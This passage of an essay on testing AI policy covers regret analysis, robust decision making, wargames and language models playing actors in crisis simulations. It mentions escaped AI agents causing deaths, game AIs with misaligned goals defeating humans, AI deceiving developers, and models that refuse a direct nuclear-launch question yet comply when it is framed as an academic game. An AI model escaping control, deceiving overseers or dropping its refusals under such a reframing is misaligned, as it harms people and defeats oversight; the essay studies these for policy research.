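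The agreement wins by only five points, however. If its score under cheating were below 15 instead of 30, its regret there would exceed 50 − 15 = 35, and the officials should choose domestic rules by this method too. An even smaller error in the last future would have the same effect, since the agreement's regret would also exceed 35 if it scored less than 45 when progress stalled. Nobody can score a treaty's effects to within five points, so these officials shouldn't treat the table as settling the matter, but they can use it to see which estimates to argue about.

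Regret also depends on which policies are in the table. Suppose someone adds a crash programme to outbuild the rival, which scores 10 if the rival complies, 70 if it cheats and 20 if progress stalls. Its largest regret is 80, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best score under cheating from 50 to 70, so the agreement's regret there rises from 20 to 40. Domestic rules now have the smallest maximum regret, although nothing about them or the agreement has changed. An official who preferred domestic rules could therefore put them ahead by adding a policy that nobody would choose.

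L. J. Savage, the statistician who proposed minimising the maximum regret, also described faults in the method. For example, people can manipulate the result by misstating their views, and an unlikely disaster can have too much influence. Lempert and colleagues, who list these and other faults he described, use regret mainly to look for futures in which a policy does badly.

### Searching for the future that breaks a policy

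Any short list of futures will leave out some that may matter. In the British set, even the highest score for global cooperation means strategic competition, softened by shared standards. None of the five futures includes a deal between the United States and China to limit AI, although CFG's Diplomacy allows for one. AI reaches expert level no earlier than 2029, even in Take-Off, but the AI Futures Project now thinks this could happen before 2028. If it does, a department that had tested a policy against all five futures would still not have tested it against expert-level AI arriving that early.

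Sets of scenarios also go out of date. In CFG's Plateau scenario, completed in April 2025, AI progress has flattened by late 2026. METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress is strong evidence against that timing, though a plateau could still come later.

Lempert and his co-authors, who worked at RAND as Kahn had, responded to these gaps by using far more futures. In robust decision making, a computer generates hundreds to millions of them, and analysts search for the ones in which a policy fails. They then revise the policy and search again.

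People affected by the decision first list the available actions, the main unknowns and the standards by which they would judge success. Analysts then build a computer model that connects these and run a candidate policy through many combinations of the unknowns. Where the policy's regret is high, they look for what those futures have in common.

The 2003 book demonstrates this on the world's economy and environment over the twenty-first century. One early candidate policy slightly sped up the reduction in pollution per unit of economic output. It did well in futures modelled on three familiar scenarios, but a wider search found many in which it did badly by environmental standards or for poorer countries. No other fixed rate did well in every future. The researchers then tried setting ten-year milestones and adjusting policy every year to meet them. This did better but still failed in some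 futures, so they added a "safety valve" that limits the cost of meeting the milestones. The final version did well in nearly all the futures they examined.

They brought in probabilities only at the end, for the few futures where the policy still failed, and asked how likely someone would have to think those futures were to prefer a different policy. The same question helps with the invented table. Leaving aside the possibility that progress stalls, the agreement scores 35 points more than domestic rules if the rival complies and 20 points fewer if it cheats. It therefore does better on average if the chance of compliance is above 20 ÷ (35 + 20), or about 36 percent. If the agreement scores only 10 under cheating, it falls 40 points behind domestic rules in that case, and the chance of compliance must be above 53 percent. Two officials who can't agree on a probability may still agree on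 whether it is above or below such a figure.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a later RAND brief (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), describes real decisions, including one Congress faced in 2007 about whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. One question was whether the guarantee cost taxpayers money. RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 unknowns. Two of them mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would decide to cover. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that the guarantee was expensive, but they had assumed that Congress would cover none of those losses, an assumption many people thought unrealistic. Under almost any other assumption about Congress, the guarantee saved money.

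AI policy contains many assumptions like that, but nobody has a reliable model of how governments and companies will respond to advanced AI. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the model only has to produce a wide range of plausible futures. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters.

More computing can't make up for factors missing from the model, though. The 2003 model had no variable for education or scientific research, so its users couldn't test spending on either. Similarly, if nobody thinks to include AI systems that deceive their developers, a computer could generate a million futures and none would contain them. The RAND team tried to reduce this problem by asking colleagues to invent surprises and adding them to the model. This still depends on human imagination, but it's much better than varying only the numbers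 the analysts already had in mind.

### Raising the pressure in steps

People can also look for where a policy fails without a computer model, by making a situation steadily harder for the policy to handle. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) applied this method to the rules of five universities in Western Australia. Poudyal collected 133 of their public documents and wrote fifteen scenarios in five groups. Each group starts with AI helping a person, moves to AI carrying out a task the person has delegated, and ends with AI acting largely on its own. In one group, a student gets private help from AI during a lecture, then sends an AI system to attend instead, and finally has an AI system represent them in an appeal.

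Testing every scenario at every university gave 75 cases, 25 at each level. Poudyal asked whether the documents recognised the situation, named someone who could decide it, gave that person criteria, set out a procedure and protected the people affected. A case passed only if nothing essential was missing. This standard makes sense because an excellent privacy policy doesn't help a student who can't find out who will decide the case.

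The rules covered 16 of the 25 cases in which AI only helped, 4 of those in which it did a delegated task, and none of those in which it acted on its own. Rules on assessed work did best, and at four of the five universities they still covered work a student had delegated to AI. The rules on representation and identity covered none of their 15 cases, including the one about private help in a lecture.

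In 50 of the 55 failures, the documents named a responsible person or office but didn't provide adequate criteria or a full procedure for making the decision. The other five were near misses. Appointing an AI officer would therefore fix very little unless the university also said how that officer should decide.

Poudyal scored every case himself, and nobody has repeated the work. He also tested only public documents, so staff at these universities might handle an unusual case sensibly without a written rule. Rules written mostly about students using chatbots unsurprisingly don't cover AI systems that enrol themselves in university life. But the method shows where each set of rules fails, which a general verdict of "unprepared" would not. Someone could test Plan A the same way, by raising the number of hidden chips until a secret project could finish before 2040.

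### Policies that change course on a signal

Once analysts know what would make a policy fail, they can plan a response. A policy with a trigger specifies what the government will do now, what it will monitor, and what it will change if a stated signal appears.

The 2013 RAND brief describes a water agency in Southern California that had written a 25-year plan without accounting for climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 futures, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. The high costs came when three conditions occurred together: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least 3 percent less of it soaking into underground reserves, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

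The researchers then kept the same early steps but added a check every five years. If the gap between projected supply and demand exceeded a set limit, the agency would take further measures. This change alone reduced failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency eventually chose a version that also expanded water recycling and storage straight away, which failed in 25.

Triggers could also improve the invented agreement. Suppose the government will fall back on domestic rules if inspectors find a hidden data centre, and will let the agreement lapse if AI progress stalls for two years. Allowing for the cost of inspections and the losses from switching late, this version might score 85 if the rival complies, 40 if it cheats and 70 if progress stalls. Its regrets would be 5, 10 and 10, so its largest regret would be 10, compared with 30 for the original agreement. Domestic rules would still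 have the better worst case, with a lowest score of 50 against 40.

Conditional rules also partly answer the complaint that proposals designed to work in several futures are bland. A government that isn't ready to stop companies from training larger models could pass a law now that requires a halt if evaluators find a particular dangerous ability. The law would impose little burden in futures where the ability never appears, and the government wouldn't have to start writing it during a crisis.

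But the signal has to arrive in time. A water agency can check every five years because reservoirs empty slowly and no one is trying to hide it. A rival government would try to conceal a data centre, and an AI company may be the only one that knows what its newest model can do. If inspectors miss the cheating, the trigger is never activated and the agreement still scores 30 or 10. A very sensitive trigger, however, could end a useful agreement over a false alarm.

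Someone also has to act when the signal comes. Davidson's main doubt about Plan A's threat to destroy data centres was whether anyone would carry it out. A trigger written into law is harder to ignore than an informal promise, at least if the law specifies who must decide that the signal has appeared, by what date, and what happens automatically if they don't decide. A future legislature could still repeal the law, so testers should include a future in which that happens.

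## What changes when people or language models play the actors?

Someone who writes a scenario alone decides what every government and company does and knows all their plans. That makes cooperation easy to write. In Morgan Plummer's story about federal examiners, the company accepts an expensive delay without a fight, and nobody was there to object on its behalf. Experts also tend to expect what they hope for. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) cites several studies that found such wishful thinking in expert assessments of new technology.

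The obvious remedy is to have different people play the actors. A player who represents China and wants to win will look for a way around the inspections, even if that changes the ending the author planned. Players can also misread each other, which rarely happens in a story whose author knows what both sides mean.

The AI Futures Project runs games like this, and two of them bear directly on Plan A. In one, the American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it was determined to prevent both human extinction and American dominance. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AI systems won easily. A player who took part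 in both games thought that China had much less leverage than the United States. Two games can't prove much, but they suggest that Plan A depends heavily on a wise American government, which the written scenario assumes without testing.

### An exercise from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to know whether a US-China limit on AI would survive the discovery of an undeclared data centre. They write a short briefing that ends with the discovery, then list the actors whose choices matter: the White House, the Chinese leadership, a leading American AI company, a European government and perhaps the AI systems themselves.

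The organisers next recruit players, preferably people who know how their actor thinks. *AGI × Animals Wargame*, held in Warsaw in September 2025, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise to explore what advanced AI would mean for animal welfare. Its organisers assigned 19 leaders of the animal movement to roles that matched their expertise, in governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaign groups and the media.

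Each player gets private goals. The Chinese player might be told that the data centre belongs to a military faction the leadership can't easily discipline. The American president might face an election in four months, and the company might stand to make a fortune if the agreement collapses. In the AI Futures Project's games, the person playing the AI systems draws the systems' goals at random, so the systems may be aligned, misaligned or a mixture.

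The game then proceeds in turns, each covering perhaps a few weeks. Players bargain privately, make promises and tell the facilitator what they are actually doing. The facilitator rules on what happens, as the Prussian umpire did. If the Americans demand an inspection within ten days and the Chinese player stalls for thirty, the facilitator has to decide whether the inspectors find chips or an empty building, and that ruling could determine the outcome of the game. The animal welfare exercise fitted four rounds into three hours, while the AI Futures Project's version can take six hours or more.

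Afterwards, the players reveal their goals and explain their choices. This is often the most useful part, because the organisers can ask what each player considered and rejected, and what information would have changed their mind. For example, if the player representing China says they would have admitted everything on the first day if they could have done it privately, the organisers have learned that the treaty should include a private way to make such admissions.

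RAND uses a simpler format, which *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In most of RAND's American exercises they play the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss what is going on and recommend a response, then hear in a second briefing how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. At the end they look back at their first decisions. Notetakers record which questions the decisions depended on and which powers or plans the players wished they had.

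This format is easy to repeat with many groups, but it gives up the main advantage of a game. All the players are on the same side, and the organisers write the second turn in advance, so they still decide what the rival does. RAND's exercises are therefore better evidence of what American officials would want in a crisis than of what anyone else would do.

### Racing, agreements and late action

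RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of these simulations. Three of the published reports cover twenty of them.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of the game most relevant to racing. Players first learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within a year. In the second turn, an American company announced that it had reached it and asked for government support.

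Players' recommendations depended on what they already feared. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to build such a system would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, including skipping the government's normal procedures. The exercise didn't settle whether to race, but it identified the factual question an official would most need answered first, which is whether the winner would gain a lasting advantage. It also didn't show how China would have replied to an offer, because nobody played Beijing.

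In the Robot Insurgency scenario, hackers appear to have taken over vehicles, drones and water systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. A week later, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and are still spreading. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times in 2025, with 50 participants in total. In every run, the players had trouble working out who was responsible. They wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help to shut down networks quickly if an AI system had escaped. They couldn't do both, and in the first turn they didn't know which had happened, so they looked for measures that would make sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

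This is a problem for any agreement that relies on retaliation, including Plan A. A government that mistakes an escaped AI's actions for a Chinese attack could destroy the relationship with China that it needs to contain the AI. A written scenario could include this mistake, but only if its author thought to keep the characters from knowing who was responsible.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players argued over whether to restrict AI models or pursue the groups likely to misuse them. The capability they wanted most was early warning of new diseases, which would be useful whichever side was right.

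European officials playing cabinet members faced a different obstacle, because the government they played had funded the company whose model was being misused. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using the company's model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on the developer's account. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, which removed most of the influence the officials had been slow to use.

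The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding to them, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on what counts as an emergency. This supports writing triggers into policy, at least for countries that want to protect a particular AI company.

None of these exercises can show that governments will act late, because the organisers begin them after the crisis has started. Smith and colleagues do this deliberately, since they expect American policy on advanced AI to develop mostly in response to incidents. The exercises do show some of the disadvantages of starting late. To find out whether officials would act earlier, organisers would have to begin a game a year before the attack and give the players other things to worry about.

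Intelligence Rising is a game about the AI race itself. Its players represent the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. It grew out of a game described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), whose designers hoped to find important decision points and gaps in research, and to "promote shared visions for beneficial AI". The last aim suits a teaching exercise better than a test, because a facilitator who hopes players will leave believing in cooperation may unintentionally run the game so that cooperation succeeds.

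Games can also show people that they have less influence than they thought. According to *AGI × Animals Wargame*, war scares and food shortages in the Warsaw game repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside, and mass campaigns struggled because governments facing a possible war were cracking down on unrest. An advocate writing a scenario alone would probably have given advocates a larger role.

### Do models escalate more than people?

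Experts are expensive and hard to assemble, so researchers have started using large language models to play the roles instead. One worry is that the models might choose more aggressive actions than the people they replace.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test, because it gave the same crisis to people and models in separate games. The 214 human players, who had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or research, formed 48 teams. Each team advised the American president as Chinese militia boats approached an aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. By the second move, a new autonomous weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The researchers then asked three OpenAI models to simulate whole teams, 80 games at a time.

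There were 21 possible actions across the two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the autonomous weapon, though only for picking targets. All three models are now several generations old, so the exact figures matter less than two other results.

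The simulated players barely differed from each other. Telling a model that a team consisted of pacifists, or of aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the team did. When a model wrote out a team's discussion, the players also got along in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", the same weakness as when a single human author writes every part.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) avoided this by having separate models play opposing leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in which two nuclear powers confronted each other. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced its own. It then privately chose its actual move, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once, choosing from thirty options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.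 The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels of escalation.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last figure for GPT-5.2 is misleading. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more violent one, and both of the model's all-out wars began this way. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a set of tactical strikes that it described as limited to military targets.

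No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly, though the models sometimes reduced their violence. Deadlines also seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

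Payne calls these rates remarkably high by historical standards, and they are. But no people played the same game, and human players, like the models, wouldn't face the deaths that restrain a real leader. The study shows that these models will use nuclear weapons in a game, but not whether they do so more readily than people would.

A study with far more data also lacks a human comparison. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models about 151 situations written by specialists in international relations, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the situations about escalation, models threatened or used nuclear weapons in between 8 percent of answers (ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM). Most of these answers were threats. Both ERNIE and GLM are Chinese models. Gemini was the most likely both to avoid escalation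 altogether (58 percent of answers) and to use nuclear weapons (1.9 percent).

Details that an exercise designer might think unimportant changed the results. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the country they were advising was North Korea. Three models chose them more often after the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. The researchers also asked each escalation question five times, changing only the order of the answer options, and all five responses matched for just 43 percent of the questions.

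When language models play the actors, the language and phrasing of a scenario may determine whether the simulated countries go to war. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game for nine models in which two invented countries compete over a resource called "oranium" and only one has nuclear weapons. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the launch was presented as a move in an academic game.

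A model can also be too peaceful for its role. In November 2025, fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers played against ChatGPT, which played Russia, in an exercise run by the National Security Institute at George Mason University. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard with a naval escort. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and staged video footage that made the Norwegians look like aggressors. The allies then disagreed over whether to keep pressing Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the attachés and outside experts on Russia found ChatGPT's play coherent and in many ways realistic.

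But Wolfe's model never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion, and the experts thought the real Russian leadership was more volatile. The model's restraint was partly due to the organisers' instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions in detail but left out Vladimir Putin's personality. Payne's models, which faced defeat if they held back, did escalate. The evidence so far shows that a designer can produce either escalation or restraint, perhaps without noticing. It doesn't support a general claim that models are more warlike than people.

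### Models as opponents for lawmakers

*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a stronger case for models as players. On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a game in which members of two House committees defended American transport networks against an AI agent during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. The agent, also called Red Kraken, was trained on Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations.

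Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. The agent began with West Coast ports. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it added attacks on the software and services that connect shippers with their customers. In the third move it attacked the AI systems that schedule cargo, corrupting the data that people would use to make decisions. A human team might have done the same, but the agent was available for the afternoon. It also adapted to what the Americans did, whereas RAND's second turn is written in advance.

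A single game can't show how well a trained agent imitates Beijing, though CSIS concluded that this one did. The rules rewarded attacks on undefended targets, so any competent opponent would have moved towards them, and nobody compared the agent's choices with those of people who know how Chinese commanders decide. Benjamin Jensen, who wrote the account with Emily Harding, also led the study in which models often changed their answers when asked again. Running Red Kraken fifty times against the same defences would show whether its campaign was a considered strategy or one of several it might have picked.

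### Models as scenario writers

Researchers have also used language models to write the whole story, with and without a policy. Barnett and colleagues (2024) started from a list of 50 harms that generative AI could do to news and public debate. They had GPT-4 write three short stories about each harm, set in the United States in 2029. They then gave it the text of Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires transparency about some uses of AI, and told it to rewrite each story as if that law were in force.

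The researchers discarded the stories for 11 of the harms after checking whether they depicted what they were supposed to. That left 117 pairs, which 234 people rated for how severe and plausible the harm was, how many people it affected and whether it fell especially on vulnerable groups. The raters thought the law reduced harms to workers and to people's wellbeing, but did little for security or social cohesion.

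The ratings depend on the assumptions about the law in GPT-4's stories. If a story said that a company labelled its AI-generated articles and readers became more careful, the raters read about a milder harm, whether or not real companies would label their articles or real readers would notice. No person or model plays the company. The method tests how people react to a story in which the law works. This helps in choosing what to study further, but it doesn't test whether the law would work.

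*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) extended this from one law to billions of possible packages of policies. It covered political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism in the media, again with three stories for each. Members of the public suggested the policies, including 31 for political manipulation. Since each of those 31 could be in or out of a package, there were 2^31 possible packages, just over two billion.

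No one could test them all, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which tries some packages, keeps the ones that score well, and combines and alters them to make new ones. The score is

score = α × (reduction in harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support),

where α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses. To find the reduction in harm, a language model rewrote the stories with the package in force, and a model adjusted to match the earlier human ratings scored them before and after, from 1 to 5. Severity counted for 65 percent and the number of people affected for 35 percent. If severity fell from 4 to 3 and the number affected fell from 4 to 3.5, the reduction would be 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.825. The research team estimated the costs themselves, with moderate agreement, and members of the public rated how much they wanted each policy.

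With equal weights, the algorithm picked only a few cheap and popular policies. When reducing harm counted most, it picked many varied ones. The formula makes both results roughly predictable, since every extra policy adds cost and little would lead the model to write that a policy made things worse. The separate ratings may be more useful than the totals. For instance, the public supported legal action against news organisations that spread fake news, with an agreement score of 5.8 out of 7, but at least one of the experts rated it legally or technically unworkable, an objection a legislator would want to know about before drafting anything.

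Unlike a single story, a search over two billion packages will also tend to select one that the model overrates, because an error in a package's favour raises its score. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they measure perceived harm, not actual harm, and they recommend the method only for deciding what deserves closer study. A good next step would be to give the winning packages to people whose job is to get around them.

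*Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (Zeng, Voinov and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several AI agents. Some represent groups with a stake in the issue and argue until they reach a decision. Others act as experts, research the consequences over the next few years and pass the result back for another round, which produces a tree of branches. The system records its evidence and reasoning at each step so that people can check them. In a trial on the Dutch dispute over nitrogen pollution from farming, it produced two futures running to 2041. Both assumed that the public would largely reject the measures, so they were little help in working out what would follow if people accepted them.

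### Why more games don't give a probability

Games are useful for finding moves that a scenario's author missed. Two examples are the fake legal claim that divided the NATO attachés and the switch from attacking ports to corrupting the data they run on. One believable move is enough to show that a plan has a gap, even if it came up in only one of fifty games.

However, nobody can turn the results into odds. An agreement with a 40 percent chance of collapsing in each game would still survive six in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.6^6 ≈ 0.05). So six successes would barely rule out a risk that large, even if the games were a fair sample of what could happen.

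The players aren't a fair sample. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency exercises, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and only seven were current or former senior officials. People who accept an invitation to a game about runaway AI probably take the subject more seriously than their colleagues do. The facilitator's rulings matter too. One player in an AI Futures Project game wished for faithful responses to players' creative strategies, and felt the game was limited by how quickly the game master could improvise. RAND's Rich Girven says its exercises aim for preparedness, not prediction, and it would be wise to hold other organisers to the same standard.

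Language models can fix the shortage of games, but they make the bias harder to see. If a model avoids concessions because of something in its training, a million games will give a very precise estimate of how often that model avoids them, but won't show how often governments do. A thousand simulated teams that all behave alike, whether pacifist or sociopathic, contain less variety than a handful of real ones. When the 2024 team asked GPT-4 for ten stories about AI and wellbeing without naming a harm, nine included mental harm and none included physical harm. The researchers had to name each harm on their list in their instructions to cover them all.

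This matters less if researchers use models to look for ways a policy could fail. The output then only has to be varied and plausible, as in robust decision making, where a computer generates futures to find the ones in which a policy fails. Researchers can get more variety by using several models from different countries, changing the wording and the language, and assigning goals that the models wouldn't choose by default, such as protecting a leader's pride.

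CSIS recommends that Congress test bills against an AI opponent while drafting them. For New York's reporting law, that would mean telling several models to act as a company's lawyers and find ways to avoid filing a report, then asking people who have worked as company lawyers which methods would work. The drafters could close those loopholes without knowing how likely any company is to use them.

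## Does working through scenarios improve judgement?

Reading a scenario about a loophole will probably affect how likely a legislator thinks companies are to use it. Most experiments on scenarios measure how reading or writing one affects such beliefs about the future.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it happening, a mental shortcut psychologists call the simulation heuristic. It works well enough in daily life, where common events are usually easy to imagine. But scenario writers try hard to make an unfamiliar future easy to imagine, so their readers may come to feel that it is likely without having learned anything about its chances.

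One result is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two events together are more likely than one of them alone. They can't be, because whenever both happen, that one happens too.

Professional forecasters also make the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a survey of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent, more than three times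 as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

The second group's logic may not have been at fault, because the two groups saw different questions. Reading about an invasion of Poland may have given the second group a useful idea that the first had not thought of. But people make the same mistake when they can see both options. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second. The extra detail was much more persuasive when it looked like a cause. When the man over 55 was a different person from the one with the heart attack, only 29 percent of another group made the error.

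Almost every detail in a scenario looks like a cause. Suppose a plan for an international agreement needs ten things to go right, and each has an 80 percent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11 percent (0.8^10). For the plan to have an even chance of success, each step would need a chance of about 93 percent. The steps might not be independent, since two governments that agree on inspections will probably find the next step easier. That would raise the plan's chance of success, though never above 80 percent. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people also underrate the chance that a careful plan will fail, because it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. In this example, each step has a 20 percent chance of failing, and the plan has about an 89 percent chance of failing if the steps are independent.

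This is a serious problem for a scenario offered as a forecast. A reader who finds every step of *AI 2027* likely should still expect events to depart from the story somewhere. The problem matters less when a scenario is used to test a plan. If inspectors in the story have to start work before anyone has built their equipment, the plan has a gap even if the rest of the story is improbable.

The fallacy can still affect the verdict, because scenario scrutiny requires a plausible story in which the proposal works, and extra detail makes a story seem more plausible. Detail does the same for stories of failure. Neil Chilson's ambitious prosecutor is easier to believe in because the scenario includes a faulty software update and a woman whose dialysis machine stops working, but those details shouldn't make a legislator think such prosecutions are more common.

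### Probabilities that add up to 158 percent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics. He found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds fairly readily, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Scenario consultants claim that imagining more possibilities cures overconfidence, so Tetlock tried their technique on some of his experts.

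Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when Tetlock simply asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. He then divided the future into many branches, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility, and asked for a probability for each. The total rose to an average of 1.58, and to 2.09 among the foxes, whose open-mindedness made them worse at this task.

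The foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs', even after the probabilities were rescaled to add up to one. An invented example shows one way this could happen. An expert gives a treaty a 20 percent chance of collapsing and an 80 percent chance of surviving. Someone then describes four separate ways it could collapse, and the expert finds each believable and gives each 15 percent. The chance of collapse is now 60 percent and the chance of survival is still 80, which adds up to 140. Scaling the total down to 100 leaves collapse at 43 percent. The expert's estimate has more than doubled because the scenarios covered only collapse.

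In a second exercise, Tetlock's experts considered the future of Japan's economy. The economist Bryan Caplan, who summarised the results for Econlib (2006), reports that the exercises led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, and that foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected. Part of this may be bad luck. Quebec's voters rejected separation by little more than one percentage point in 1995, and if they had approved it, the experts who took a break-up seriously would have looked wise. But luck cannot explain probabilities that add up to 158 percent, since they would be wrong whatever the outcome.

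Training can help with this. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive no training, scenario training or probability training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Each group had roughly 530 people, and each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to generate new futures and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against letting probabilities add up to more than one. The probability course taught them to look at how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates.

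The researchers used Brier scores, which run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Over the first year, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. The benefit of scenario training seems to have come mostly early in a question. In the first week, team members with scenario training averaged 0.36, compared with 0.42 for team members without training. By the middle of the question both groups scored 0.33, and in the last week those with scenario training did slightly worse.

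That pattern makes sense if scenarios mainly help people notice possibilities, which is most useful before the news has ruled many of them out. It doesn't contradict Tetlock's result, because the course included a warning against the mistake his experts had made. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that, in a longer series of tournaments, less than an hour of training against common errors of judgement improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent.

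### Experts choosing what to build

Most organisations that use scenarios want help with a decision and have little use for dozens of probabilities. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied how scenarios affect such decisions in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They found only three earlier experiments, all on students. In one, from 1993, business students gave wider forecast ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In another, from 1996, psychology students became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts of things like the murder rate in Chicago. The third, from 2013, found that scenarios made students less sensitive to how a decision was framed. Those students also rated their decisions as better, but their own ratings are weak evidence that the decisions had improved.

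Phadnis and colleagues instead worked with executives, officials and other specialists at three workshops on American freight transport. At the first two, participants began by answering a questionnaire about which roads, railways and port facilities an agency should build over the next thirty years, and how sure they were. Each then read one randomly assigned scenario and spent the morning judging the projects as if that future were coming. In the afternoon everyone heard how the projects had fared in the other scenarios. They answered the same questionnaire again after the morning session and after the afternoon session.

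The scenarios had no overall effect on confidence. At the ocean port workshop, average confidence was 0.811 at the start and 0.814 at the end, although nearly 70 percent of individual judgements changed. At a state transport department, more than half the judgements changed, but overall confidence did not shift significantly. So scenarios may not correct experts' overconfidence, but they didn't make it worse in these workshops.

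Reading a single scenario tended to push people towards projects that were useful in it and away from those that were wasteful. When experts at the port changed their minds about a project that was useful in their assigned future, 63 percent of the changes favoured the project, compared with 47 percent of changes overall. When the project was wasteful in that future, 69 percent of the changes went against it. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed about 37 percent of their judgements, roughly half the usual rate.

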